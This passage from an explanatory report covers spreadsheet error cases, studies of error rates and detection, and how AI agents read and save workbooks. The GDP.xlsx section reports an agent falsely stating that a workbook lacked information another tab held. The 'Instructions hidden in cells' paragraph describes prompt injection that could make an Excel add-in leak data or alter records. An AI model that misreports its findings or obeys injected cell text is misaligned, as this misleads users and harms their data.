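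GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports that the new method put the office's Value at Risk at $67 million for the first quarter of 2012, compared with $129 million under the old method. These totals don't show how much of the gap came from the one formula, because the bank had changed the whole method. The new method also didn't simply halve every result, since both methods gave $60 million for the first quarter of 2011.

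The formula was also not the only cause of the trading loss. Coblenz and colleagues write that the affair "stemmed from a spreadsheet error, costing the company $6.2B", but the investigations describe broader causes. The bank's own report blamed the loss on a misguided plan to reduce a regulatory measure of its risk while staying profitable, and on a series of management failures, according to *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss*. Treasury & Risk (2013) says the report gave the spreadsheet only part of the blame.

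The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) was harsher. According to Investment Executive's summary, the bank's Chief Investment Office deliberately misstated the value of its trades to hide hundreds of millions of dollars in losses, and disregarded several signs of growing risk. A correct formula might have revealed the risk sooner, but it would not have made managers act, and they had already ignored other warnings.

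### England's missing COVID-19 cases

In autumn 2020, Public Health England, which then counted coronavirus cases, used an old Excel file format to combine test results from laboratories. That format holds only 65,536 rows per sheet, a sixteenth of the current limit. Each case took up several rows, so the files filled up quickly as infections rose. Results beyond the last row did not reach the national system.

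The agency announced in early October that the daily figures for 25 September to 2 October had left out 15,841 cases. No formula was wrong, and every row that got through was accurate. The published totals were still in the thousands and rising, as people expected. Comparing the number of records the laboratories sent with the number the agency loaded would have exposed the loss.

The people concerned had received their test results, but contact tracers, who were supposed to warn others they might have infected, didn't get their details on time. *Excel autocorrect errors are plaguing gene research* says this compromised contact tracing for eight days while cases were rising fast.

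The row limit therefore caused an undercount and delayed tracing, but it didn't cause the autumn rise in infections, which had already begun. The delay probably allowed some more infections, but their number depends on how many contacts the tracers would have reached and how many of them would have stayed at home. The limit was well known, and the failure was using the old format for a growing list without checking whether all the rows had arrived.

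### Gene names that turn into dates

Some gene names look like dates. Excel can change SEPT1 to 1 September, or MARCH1 to 1 March, without warning. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) found that Excel and Google Sheets both did this when a user typed the names, pasted them or opened a text file containing them. LibreOffice and Gnumeric, another free program, did not.

Several studies have searched the spreadsheets that scientists publish alongside their papers:

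| Study | What it covered | Share with gene name errors |
|---|---|---|
| *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* | Papers in 18 journals, 2005–2015 | 19.6% (704 of 3,597) |
| Abeysooriya and colleagues | Open-access papers, 2014–2020 | 30.9% (3,436 of 11,117) |
| Abeysooriya and colleagues, latest year | Open-access papers, 2020 | 31.4% (698 of 2,223) |
| *Gene Updater* | Files from selected journals, June 2022 | 34.6% (28 of 81) |

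All these percentages are based only on papers or files that contain gene lists. The 2021 study covered more journals, and its software also recognised dates that had turned into five-digit numbers, which is how spreadsheet programs store dates internally. Its higher rate therefore doesn't mean that researchers had become more careless. The rate in that study stayed close to 30% every year.

The figure for June 2022 is the latest, but it is based on only 81 files and is a rate per file instead of per paper. The 2021 study's rate for 2020 was 23% when counted by file. Because the June 2022 sample is small and was chosen differently, the difference between the two rates is weak evidence of an increase.

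The committee that names human genes changed some of the names because Excel was converting them to dates. SEPT1 is now SEPTIN1, and MARCH1 is now MARCHF1. Since 2023, Excel has also let users switch off some automatic conversions. Neither change repairs files that researchers have already published, and many other species still have genes with names that Excel may convert.

A paper counts as affected if a single gene name in a long list has turned into a date, so these rates don't mean that a third of genetics findings are wrong. Researchers also often introduce these errors while preparing files for publication, after they have finished their analysis. Abeysooriya and colleagues acknowledge the argument that such errors have little effect on a paper's conclusions, but see them as a symptom of relying too heavily on spreadsheets.

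The harm is more direct for anyone who reuses the lists, because a search for MARCH1 will no longer find the gene. Changing the cell's format back to text produces a five-digit number instead of the gene name. Sometimes the original name can't be recovered from the cell alone. The genes MARC1 and MARCH1 both become 1 March, and *Gene Updater*, a tool for repairing these files, could not tell them apart unless another column described the gene.

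## How often people make spreadsheet errors, and how often they find them

Researchers have estimated how common spreadsheet errors are by asking people to build workbooks in a laboratory and by auditing workbooks that organisations already use, because the rate can't be worked out from publicly reported failures.

### Errors people make while building a workbook

In most laboratory studies, people build a small workbook from a written description, and the researchers compare it with a model solution. Panko's *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) describes one such task, pricing a wall 20 feet long, 6 feet tall and 2 feet thick. Two workers each work three eight-hour days at $10 an hour, and benefits add 20% to their wages. Lava rock costs $3 per cubic foot, and the bid adds 30% to the total cost. The correct bid is $1,684.80. Someone who forgets the second worker gets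 $1,310.40, which looks just as reasonable.

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) summarises 14 of these studies, in which 967 people worked alone. On average, 3.9% of cells contained an error. This percentage, the cell error rate, counts only the cells where mistakes begin. Forgetting the second worker is therefore one error, even though it also makes the total cost and the bid wrong.

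The rate depends on the task and on who does it. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, lists results for the wall and for a harder task, a two-year income forecast for a company that sells cookers:

| Task and builders | Workbooks | Workbooks with an error | Cell error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, undergraduates | 102 | 35% | 2.2% |
| Wall, business graduates with little experience | 26 | 35% | 2.1% |
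| Wall, business graduates with considerable experience | 17 | 24% | 1.1% |
| Income forecast, students alone | 35 | 86% | 4.6% |
| Income forecast, students in groups of three | 15 | 27% | 1.0% |

The experienced builders did better on the wall task, but the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. Working in teams of three helped much more, although only 15 teams took part.

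Professional programmers make mistakes at similar rates. In four large collections of software inspections that Panko cites, between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines of code contained an error. Panko concludes that the errors come from human fallibility rather than from spreadsheet programs. But software companies spend about a third of their effort on testing, while few people test a workbook systematically.

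### Errors in workbooks already in use

The most detailed field audit is *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* by Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009). They asked businesses, a college, a state agency and their own business school's contacts for important workbooks that people had finished and used for some time. They also took some from software companies' websites. They left out workbooks that were very simple or had complex macros, and some with broken links. The final 50 workbooks contained 270,722 formulas.

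The auditors were business and engineering students and recent graduates with about ten hours of training. They ran two checking programs and then read the formulas they hadn't already reviewed. They couldn't ask the builders any questions, so they accepted a suspicious formula unless they were confident it was wrong.

The researchers counted errors in two ways. The broad count included risky practices, such as typing numbers into formulas, even if the result was right, so it covered many latent errors. The narrow count was meant to include only wrong results, but some cases were hard to classify. If a workbook listed inflation as 4% but a formula used 3.5%, the researchers counted a wrong result, although 3.5% might have been the correct figure.

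| Measure | Broad count | Wrong results only |
|---|---|---|
| Workbooks with at least one error | 47 of 50 (94%) | 43 of 50 (86%) |
| Separate mistakes | 483 | 281 |
| Formula cells affected | 4,855 (1.79%) | 2,353 (0.87%) |
| Workbooks with a cell error rate below 2% | 46% | 68% |
| Workbooks with a cell error rate below 5% | 70% | 90% |
| Highest cell error rate in one workbook | 28% | 17% |

A typical rate of 1% or 2% is therefore a poor guide to the rate in any particular workbook. Hardcoded values were the most common fault in the broad count, with 182 cases, but only 31 of them gave wrong results. Almost half of the mistakes that gave wrong results were references to the wrong cells.

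### Why the laboratory rate is higher

Experimenters know what a workbook should contain, so they can count a missing cost as an error. Omissions made up 31% of the errors in one experiment that Panko (2016) cites and 53% in another. Powell and colleagues' auditors could recognise an omission only when a formula used a blank cell, and they found 13 omissions among 483 mistakes. They almost certainly missed many others.

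Workbooks in use may also actually contain fewer errors. Their builders usually know the subject, and people have had time to find and correct mistakes, whereas researchers in an experiment count errors as soon as the builder finishes. The audit can't show how much of the gap comes from better workbooks and how much from errors the auditors missed.

The two kinds of study also count errors differently. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) explain in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* that a wrong SUM formula copied into three more cells is one mistake but four error cells. The field rates include all four. Each mistake in the audit affected ten cells on average. Laboratory workbooks are too small for much copying, and some experiments count a repeated mistake only once.

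### The chance of at least one error

Even a low cell error rate can make an error likely somewhere in a workbook. Suppose each cell has a chance *p* of containing an error, so its chance of being right is 1 − *p*. If errors are independent, the chance that all *n* cells are right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1% and *n* is 100, the chance that every cell is right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%. At the same *p*, the chance of at least one error is 3.9% for the four formulas in the sales workbook and 99.3% for 500 formulas.

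Independence means that an error in one cell makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Copying breaks this assumption. If someone writes one wrong formula and copies it down a column, every copy is usually wrong too. Here is what happens to 100 cells if each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong when someone first writes it:

| How the 100 cells were filled | Chance of at least one error | Cells affected by one mistake |
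|---|---|---|
| 100 formulas written separately | 63.4% | 1 |
| 10 formulas, each filling 10 cells | 9.6% | 10 |
| 1 formula filling all 100 cells | 1% | 100 |

In all three cases, one cell in 100 is wrong on average. Copying makes the workbook more likely to have no errors, but a single mistake does more damage.

For this reason, Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, uses the number of formulas that people wrote separately as *n*. The choice makes a large difference. The median workbook in Powell and colleagues' audit had 1,294 formulas, so if each had a 1% chance of being wrong, at least one error would be almost certain. But the median number of different formulas was only 105 by one checking program's count and 193 by the other's, which lowers the chance of at least one error to 65% or 86%.

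Errors can also cluster without copying. A builder who misunderstands the cost rate may use it wrongly in several cells, and some builders are more careful than others. If the same number of errors falls in fewer workbooks, more workbooks have none, so the formula overstates how many contain an error.

### How many errors reviewers find

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) asked 60 students to inspect a workbook with eight planted errors and took measures to stop them from rushing. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors, about five of the eight.

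The students then met in 20 groups of three and inspected the workbook again. The groups found 83% of the errors. This gain came entirely from combining the members' lists, since no group found an error that all its members had missed when working alone. One group missed an error that a member had found earlier.

If each student had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, three students together would have found 95%. The groups found fewer because some errors were harder to find than others, and people tended to miss the same ones. A second reviewer is therefore less useful than the first reviewer's success rate would suggest.

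Other experiments give similar results. Across nine of them, with more than 1,000 participants in total, people found an average of 60% of the errors, according to Panko (2016).

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones people make naturally. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reports a test using 44 workbooks that students had built for an earlier study, containing 97 natural errors. Other students each inspected one workbook without knowing whether it contained any errors. Together they found 54 of the 97, or 56%, which is close to the results with planted errors.

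### Which errors they miss

The students in that study found 69% of execution errors, in which the builder had the right idea but entered it wrongly, such as by clicking the wrong cell. They found only 48% of planning errors, in which the builder had the wrong idea. Planning errors are harder to see because the formula does what its author intended. They made up 84% of the natural errors.

Aurigemma and Panko also report an experiment by Warren Anderson, in which 65 people with an average of nearly seven years' spreadsheet experience looked for 15 planted errors. They found 37% of them on average, and success varied greatly by type:

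| Planted error | People who found it |
|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% |
| Formula contains 25 instead of C25 | 55% |
| Range is incomplete | 52% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
| Typing mistake in the data | 32% |
| Number stored as text | 15% |
| Faulty VLOOKUP | 6% |

Reviewers need to know how the program treats text and lookups to recognise the last two errors. But almost half of the reviewers also missed a range that was too short, which they could have recognised without special knowledge.

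People who find an error don't always repair it correctly. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) planted a formula that took a figure from the wrong cell on another sheet and multiplied it by four. The right cell already held a yearly figure, so the formula should not have multiplied it. Only 38% of the professionals and 12% of the students repaired it correctly. Another 46% of the professionals noticed a problem but made the wrong change. Most of them corrected the reference and left the multiplication, which made the result four times too large.

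### Professionals and students

Most of these experiments used students, so their results might understate what an accountant can do. Bishop and McDaid gave the same three-sheet workbook, with 42 planted errors, to 13 professionals and 34 accounting and finance students. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors and the students 58%. For errors in formulas, the figures were 79% and 63%. The professionals were also faster, taking 28 minutes on average compared with 36 for the students. *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis* (2008) also reports that professionals did better than students by a statistically significant margin.

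Experience did not help with every error. One formula checked spending against a limit of 7,000 when the instructions gave 70,000. Fewer professionals (38%) than students (58%) corrected it. Nearly all the professionals looked at the cell exactly twice, and those who corrected it spent only 14 seconds on the first visit. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula so easily that they didn't read it closely.

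In an earlier experiment, Galletta and colleagues found that experienced users worked faster but did not find more errors in formulas. Bishop and McDaid point out that participants in that experiment rated their own expertise. Their own comparison of professionals and students also has a weakness, because the professionals had no time limit while the students had to finish in a one-hour class. It's reasonable to expect professionals to do somewhat better, but those in Bishop and McDaid's study still left more than a quarter of the errors in place.

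Bishop and McDaid also recorded which cells each person selected. People who inspected more cells corrected more errors, and the number of cells inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in errors corrected. However, in another experiment by Galletta and colleagues, which Powell and colleagues describe, people who could see the formulas found no more errors than people who saw only the values. That result counts against Chauhan's argument that visible formulas make an AI system's work easy to check.

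### Confidence

People are usually too confident about workbooks they have built. In the income forecast experiment, the 35 students who worked alone estimated, on average, an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% of them had made one. When Panko showed one class the results and asked who thought they had built one of the few correct workbooks, well over half raised their hands.

Part of the problem is that people underestimate how small risks add up. In a second experiment, students estimated a 12.5% chance of an error in any single cell. At that rate, a task that needed 42 cells would have a 99.6% chance of containing at least one error, but the students' estimates for whole workbooks were far lower.

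That experiment also tested whether a warning would reduce errors. Before starting, 28 students read what percentage of earlier participants had made errors in the same tasks, and 27 did not. Seven of the warned students (25%) got both of their workbooks right, compared with two of the others (7%). With numbers this small, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Reviewers are overconfident too. The students who worked alone to inspect Panko's workbook overestimated how well they had done. In a 1996 study by Reithel and colleagues, people trusted a long, neatly formatted spreadsheet more than a short one or a messy one. Longer spreadsheets have more places for errors, and neat formatting is no evidence that the formulas are right.

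### The dispute over how many workbooks contain errors

Many articles state that about 95% of spreadsheets contain errors. For example, *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (Poon, Lau and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of 94% for spreadsheets in use. But that paper is a literature review that did not involve testing any workbooks, and it gives the figure as background, citing two earlier works.

Panko's estimate that 94% of workbooks contain errors comes from combining audits of 85 workbooks. Two accountancy firms supplied 45 of these, and another 30 were models for financing large projects, from a study by Lawrence and Lee. Powell and colleagues object that most of the auditors explained little about what they counted as an error. Lawrence and Lee also used first drafts, which the builders later revised six times on average. Their figures counted "issues" that the auditors raised rather than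 confirmed errors.

The measured error rate depends on which audits are counted. Panko's summary from 2000 covers 367 workbooks, and 24% of them had errors. Most of the workbooks came from a 1992 tax audit that reported only errors large enough to require extra tax. Of the 54 workbooks audited from 1997 onwards, 91% had errors.

None of these samples represents spreadsheets in general. A firm is more likely to pay for an audit of a large, important model than of a holiday rota. Powell and colleagues deliberately left out very small workbooks, which they believe are very common, so their figure of 94% applies only to larger ones. Counting only errors that produce wrong results lowers that figure to 86%.

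The audits may also undercount errors. Aurigemma and Panko note that Powell and colleagues' auditors spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each workbook and did not discuss its purpose with the builder. The auditors probably missed many planning errors as a result.

Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, audited 25 workbooks from five organisations and discussed every suspected error with the person who had built the workbook. The auditors had raised 381 issues, but only 117 turned out to be errors. Nine of the workbooks had no errors.

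The study also measured what happened when someone corrected each error:

- 47 of the 117 errors had no effect on the results, often because the wrong cell and the right one held the same value.
- Of the 66 errors whose effect the researchers could express as a percentage change, 47 changed a result by less than 10%.
- Four errors changed a result by more than 100%, and the largest error in money terms was over $100 million.

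Some builders already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but accepted it because the answer was correct or close enough. According to their builders, few of the workbooks had errors that made them useless. This supports the objection that many errors don't change a decision. But the researchers measured changes in numbers and did not track the decisions. Some of the errors that had no effect may also be latent.

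Error rates also differ between organisations. All five workbooks from one small consulting firm were free of errors. Croll (*In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence*, 2008) calculates that if a quarter of workbooks are free of errors, the chance of five in a row is 0.25^5, or about 0.1%, and concludes that the firm almost certainly had a process for preventing errors. The calculation assumes a random sample, but volunteers supplied the workbooks and Croll singled out the firm after seeing its results. Still, the firm shows that a high error rate is not inevitable.

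Most large business workbooks that researchers have audited contained at least one error, and around 1% of their formulas gave wrong results, but nobody has a good estimate for all spreadsheets. In the study that measured the effects of errors, 11 of the 25 workbooks contained an error that changed a number.

### What carries over to AI edits

None of these experiments tested people reviewing an AI system's edits. AI systems may almost never mistype a number but still misunderstand a request, so researchers need to test them directly rather than assume they make errors at the same rates as people.

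When an agent edits a spreadsheet, the results on finding errors are more relevant than those on making them, because the reviewer is still a person reading a spreadsheet. Review is worth doing, but it can leave many errors in place. If 5% of the agent's edits contain one error each, and the reviewer finds and correctly fixes 60% of those errors, 2% of the edits will still contain an error.

The true success rate could be higher than 60%, because a reviewer who knows what the agent was supposed to do and which cells it changed has much less to search than the students did. The rate could also be lower, because the participants in these experiments knew they were looking for errors, unlike the Google Sheets users in the Kale study, many of whom missed faulty formulas. If an agent makes few typing mistakes, a larger share of its errors may be planning errors, of which reviewers found only 48%.

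Judging by the audits, a large business workbook probably contains errors before the agent changes anything. A latent error, such as the hardcoded 700 in the revenue formula, can make the profit wrong after a correct edit, and a reviewer who checks only the agent's changes won't find it.

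## What AI systems miss when they read a workbook and lose when they save it

Before the language model in an AI system can read a workbook, other software has to convert it into text or a picture, and every way of doing this leaves something out. Saving the file afterwards can also delete parts of the workbook, including parts the model never read.

### Why a model rarely gets the whole workbook

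Language models read text as tokens, short pieces of words and numbers, and each model can accept only a limited number at once. Spreadsheets use up that limit quickly. *SpreadsheetLLM* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sheet with 576 rows and 23 columns that took 61,240 tokens to write out with every cell's address. At that rate, a sheet of 300,000 cells would take about 1.4 million.

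Long inputs also cost more, take longer to process and can make answers worse. In *FinSheet-Bench*, Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI model configurations on questions about lists of companies owned by investment funds. On average, they answered 86.2% of the questions correctly for the easiest file, but only 48.6% for the largest, which listed 152 companies in eight funds. Newer models handled large files better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ten, scored 82% on the largest file.

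A third difficulty is that converting a grid to text flattens its rows and columns into a single line. Cheng (2026), in *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models*, points out that a model may have to count commas to work out which column a number belongs to, and can miscount.

Developers therefore choose what to pass on. The table shows what a model might receive about revenue in the sales workbook.

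| Form | What the model receives | What it doesn't receive |
|---|---|---|
| Table of values | The word "Revenue" followed by 14000 | Formulas, cell addresses, colours and comments |
| Addresses with formulas | Summary!B2, =Sales!B8\*Inputs!B2, 14,000 | Colours, comments and drawings, unless the software adds them |
| Compressed summary | A note that Summary!B2 holds a whole number | Many exact values and, in some versions, formulas |
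| Image | A picture of a cell showing 14,000 | Formulas, and anything hidden or outside the picture |
| Tools that fetch parts on request | Whatever the agent asks for | Whatever the agent doesn't ask for |

### Tables of values

Ravnik and colleagues made their tables with a program that read each sheet from left to right and top to bottom and put commas between the cells. Where a cell held a formula, the program wrote the stored result instead. It left out row numbers and column letters.

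In this form, the Summary sheet is three short lines. A model could read the profit from them, but they don't show that the profit depends on the price, or even that Excel calculated it.

The program also included hidden rows without marking them as hidden. If Barclays' lawyers had given their spreadsheet to an AI system this way, the 179 unwanted contracts would have looked like all the others, apart from the "N" beside them. The program output numbers as stored rather than as displayed, so a cost rate that people see as 60% could reach the model as 0.604.

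The conversion also lost much of the layout. When someone merges three cells to make a wide heading, only the first keeps the text, so the model receives a heading above one column and nothing above the other two. It dropped bold text too, which often marks subtotals in financial spreadsheets. A model that treats a subtotal as an ordinary row may count the same money twice.

These losses probably explain some of the wrong answers in *FinSheet-Bench*, but the study can't show how many because it gave the models the spreadsheets only as text. The models also had to do arithmetic from that text alone. They got 89.1% of simple lookups right, but only 19.6% of the questions that asked for a median ratio for every fund.

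### Formulas and compressed summaries

Adding addresses and formulas lets the model follow the links between cells but makes the text much longer. When Dong and colleagues also added each cell's colours, borders and bold type, the results got worse, partly because these details used up space and partly because the models of the time made poor use of them.

Their solution was to compress the sheet in three steps:

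1. Keep the rows and columns near the edges of each table, and remove similar ones in between. This cut the sheet of 576 rows and 23 columns to 24 rows and 8 columns.
2. List each different value once, with the addresses of all the cells that contain it, and skip empty cells.
3. Replace numbers with a description of their type or format, such as a date or a percentage.

The sheet then took 708 tokens instead of 61,240. Only the second step keeps all the information. The third makes 18,476 and 18,674 look the same, which Dong and colleagues considered acceptable because the model could still tell that the column held revenue. A model can use the result to find a table on a sheet but not to find a wrong number in that table.

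To answer questions about the data, SpreadsheetLLM first had the model pick the relevant table from a summary that left out the tables' middle rows, then gave it that table with those rows restored. On 307 questions about 64 spreadsheets, this raised GPT-4's accuracy from 46.6% to 68.4%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but any model that picks the wrong table in the first step may never see the right one.

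SpreadsheetLLM's summary uses values but not formulas. Cheng, who works for a company that sells spreadsheet software, designed a summary that includes them. In Cheng's example, a sales list has 909 rows, and column E multiplies the two columns to its left. The formulas =C2\*D2 and =C3\*D3 look different, but Excel can also write references by their distance from the formula's cell. Every formula in the column then becomes =RC[-1]\*RC[-2], which multiplies the cell one place to the left by the cell two places to the left. The summary can therefore describe all 909 cells with one formula, the data type, and a few values from the top and bottom.

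By Cheng's rules, a typed number among those formulas should get its own entry, because it breaks the pattern. But a quantity of 90 that should be 9 would stay hidden in the middle of its column, because the cells around it also contain numbers.

Cheng compared the summary with plain tables of cells on 50 tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Twelve tasks needed no spreadsheet content, and the summary alone was enough for another 11. On the remaining 27, the model requested 77% fewer cells with the summary than without it. Cheng then ran every task three times with each method. The model failed at least once on 22 tasks when using plain tables, and it succeeded all three times on 16 of those when using the summary. This comparison favours the summary because it starts from tasks on which plain tables failed and leaves out how often the opposite happened. The summary method has no special handling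 for merged cells and doesn't use formatting systematically.

### Images and tools

A picture of the sheet keeps most of what text loses, such as colours, borders and crossed-out words. But it leaves out formulas and shows only displayed values, so 60.4% may appear as 60%. A large sheet also needs many pictures, or the numbers become too small to read. Ren, Zhan and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Real-World Spreadsheet Understanding with Multi-Agent Multi-Format Reasoning*, criticise AI systems that treat spreadsheets as plain text for missing such visual cues. Their own system reads a workbook step by step instead of loading it all at once.

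Microsoft's Excel agent also starts with a summary and fetches more detail when it needs it. Sending all the data, with details of every chart and pivot table, "would overwhelm any current model", according to *Building Agent Mode in Excel*, a post by a Microsoft employee on the company's Excel blog (tmobrien, 2025). The summary, or "blueprint", covers the layout, values, formula dependencies, and charts and other objects.

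Formula dependencies are an advantage over a table of values. The post doesn't mention comments, cell colours or hidden rows as part of the blueprint. The agent may be able to request them, but it would need a reason to do so.

Anthropic's Excel add-in reads the cells, formulas and tabs of the open workbook but can't access other workbooks, according to *Claude in Excel*, an Anthropic help page from the add-in's test period.

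### The GDP.xlsx test

Agents that can open any part of a file still miss a lot. The best recent evidence is *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a test by Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. It contains 70 requests written by professionals in 13 fields, including construction, healthcare and insurance. Each request comes with one file, for a total of 58 Excel workbooks and 12 CSV files. Together the files have 2.18 million filled cells, and the median file has about 3,600.

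The professionals wrote as they would to a colleague, and most didn't say where to look. Only 12 of the 70 requests contain the word "tab" or "sheet". Most tasks combine several of these demands:

| What the task requires | Tasks out of 70 |
|---|---|
| Applying rules, dates or exceptions | 50 |
| Connecting information on different sheets | 41 |
| Calculating in several dependent steps | 29 |
| Deciding which of several sources to trust | 24 |
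| Reading layout, colours, crossed-out text or comments | 21 |
| Noticing that the request is wrong or the file can't answer it | 14 |

Garre and colleagues tested 20 models and settings from 12 developers, with five attempts at each task. The agents had up to an hour per attempt and could write Python code, use openpyxl and recalculate the file in LibreOffice. An AI judge, which could also open the file, checked each answer against about 11 criteria on average. An attempt passed only if it met all of them. In 39 tasks, the answer had to include every item in a set and nothing else.

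When Surge AI released the test on September 30, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed 38.3% of its attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.1%. No other model passed more than 25%, and the median was 19.3%.

The all-or-nothing grading lowers scores considerably. If an answer has a 90% chance of meeting each of 11 criteria, and the chances are independent, it meets all 11 only 31% of the time. Gemini could therefore score 38.3% even if most of what it wrote was right. But the strictness suits the work, because a manager who asks which products are ready to ship can't use a list that is 90% right without knowing which part is wrong.

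Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 82.4% of the investment fund questions in *FinSheet-Bench* but passed only about 10% of its attempts at GDP.xlsx. The fund questions were short and had a single answer each, whereas GDP.xlsx required the agent to find the evidence and then get everything right. Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which shows how fast models are improving at this.

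### The missing tenancies

One of Surge AI's public tasks uses a workbook of rented properties. The user asks for a table of tenancies whose rent discount is about to end or whose lease can still be ended early under a break clause. Nine tenancies qualify.

The model Muse Spark 1.3 listed six of the nine leases that belonged in the table, all with a discount about to end. It missed the three that qualified only because the tenant could end the lease early. That information was on a separate tab named BreakClauses, and a filter on the sheet also hid one of the three leases.

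The filter would have hidden that row from a person looking at the grid, but code normally reads filtered and hidden rows like any others. The agent's main failure was not checking the second half of the request against the tab that held the answer. The user would have received a tidy table with six correct rows and no sign that three were missing.

Garre and colleagues examined three other failures:

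- OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra had to find all the codes that a health survey used for housebound patients. It gave three of the eight, although all eight were in the same list. It also didn't mention that one of the forms had no field for arthritis, which the user had asked about.
- Gemini 3.8 Flash named the wrong electrical cabinet. Only a diagram pasted onto a sheet had the right one.
- GPT 6 Astra recommended two products as equally ready, and stated that the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification. Another tab did identify them, and it showed that only one product was cleared.

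The last answer could do the most damage, because a user who reads that the information isn't there has little reason to look for it.

In all four cases, the agent could have accessed the evidence. A few lines of Python can list every tab, comment, filter and embedded image in a workbook. But agents often load workbooks into data frames, which are Python tables that keep the values but drop formats, comments and drawings. An agent that works only from a data frame can't see the cell colours, so it misses any information they carry.

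### What the scores mean for edits

The test overstates how often agents fail at ordinary requests. Each professional started from a kind of work that AI models had already failed at, so the 70 tasks are harder for AI than a random sample. Four failures are also too few to show which kinds of evidence agents miss most.

GDP.xlsx did not test editing either, because the judge graded only the written answer and ignored any file the agent made. But an agent has to find the right cells before it can change them. Asked to highlight the nine tenancies, an agent that read the workbook as Muse Spark did would have highlighted only six. An agent can avoid some of these problems when editing, because many requests name the cell or table to change. Raising the price in Inputs!B2 takes much less searching than finding every lease that can end early.

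### Instructions hidden in cells

The user's request and the workbook's contents both reach the model as text, so it may mistake a sentence in a cell, formula or comment for part of the request. An attacker can exploit this by putting such a sentence where the user is unlikely to see it, which is known as prompt injection. Anthropic found in its own tests that, in some unusual situations, this could make its add-in reveal private data, or change or delete records. The add-in can ask for approval before it uses functions that fetch outside data, open files or run commands. Anthropic also advises people to review every change and to use the add-in only with spreadsheets they trust, which excludes downloaded templates and files from outside suppliers. This advice is sound but hard to follow in jobs that mostly involve other people's files.

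### Missing and outdated stored results

Writing to a workbook has its own risks, especially when an agent edits the saved file with code. openpyxl's *Tutorial* explains that the library can load either the formulas or the results Excel last stored, so the agent has to choose one when it opens the file.

Suppose an agent loads the sales workbook's formulas, changes the price to 22 and saves. Because openpyxl can't calculate, it saves the formulas without results. If the agent reopens the file to read the new profit, it finds an empty cell. *Formulas are becoming blank*, a user's report to the library's developers, describes the same problem. The user changed two inputs, saved the workbook and then could not read any results from the formulas on another sheet.

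Loading the results instead is more dangerous, because openpyxl then treats them as ordinary numbers. If the agent changes the price and saves, it replaces every formula with its stored result. In *How to save in openpyxl without losing formulae?* (2015), a user discovered this after clicking on the cells and finding no formulas. In the sales workbook, the price would be 22 but the profit would still be 5,600. Excel could not correct the profit, because its formula would be gone.

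XlsxWriter, another Python library, creates new workbooks. According to its documentation, it stores 0 as the result of every formula by default and marks the file to be recalculated when someone opens it. This works in Excel, but file viewers, PDF converters and some phone apps can't calculate formulas, so they show the 0. A programmer can supply a different result to store, but those programs will then show that number even if it is wrong.

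The table compares these cases for a price of 22, when the profit should be 6,160.

| How someone made the change | Stored profit | Profit after Excel recalculates |
|---|---|---|
| In Excel, with automatic calculation | 6,160 | 6,160 |
| In Excel, with manual calculation and no recalculation on saving | 5,600 | 6,160 |
| With openpyxl, after loading formulas | None | 6,160 |
| With openpyxl, after loading results | 5,600, as a typed number | 5,600 |
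| With XlsxWriter, in a newly built copy | 0 | 6,160 |

An empty cell or a 0 at least looks odd. The two cases of 5,600 look normal, and one of them is permanent.

Some users have asked for openpyxl to load formulas and their results together. A reply in the mailing-list discussion *access calculated value without resorting to data_only* gives reasons for refusing: a program may never have calculated the result, and an existing result may be out of date. To check its work, an agent therefore has to recalculate the file in a program such as LibreOffice before reading the numbers.

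Some agents calculate the answer in Python instead of in the workbook. GRID's *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* argues that this turns a spreadsheet problem into a programming problem, and that the conversion usually loses something. GRID sells software that calculates spreadsheets, so it has an interest in making this argument. But the risk is real, because the Python code can differ from the workbook's formulas, and an agent that pastes its answers into the workbook leaves hardcoded values there.

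### What saving can remove

openpyxl doesn't change one cell and leave the rest of the file alone. It reads the workbook into its own format and then writes a new file, which lacks anything the library didn't read. Some losses depend on settings that the code has to choose when it opens the file:

| Part of the workbook | What happens when openpyxl saves |
|---|---|
| Macros | They disappear unless the code asks to keep them |
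| Shapes, and any text inside them | They disappear |
| Formatting of single words within a cell | It disappears unless the code asks to keep it |
| Comments on the covered cells of a merged block | They disappear, with a warning |
| Links to other workbooks | They remain unless the code drops them |

The openpyxl code issues its warning about comments to whoever runs it, so when an agent runs the code, a person might never see it. The library also overwrites an existing file of the same name without a confirmation prompt.

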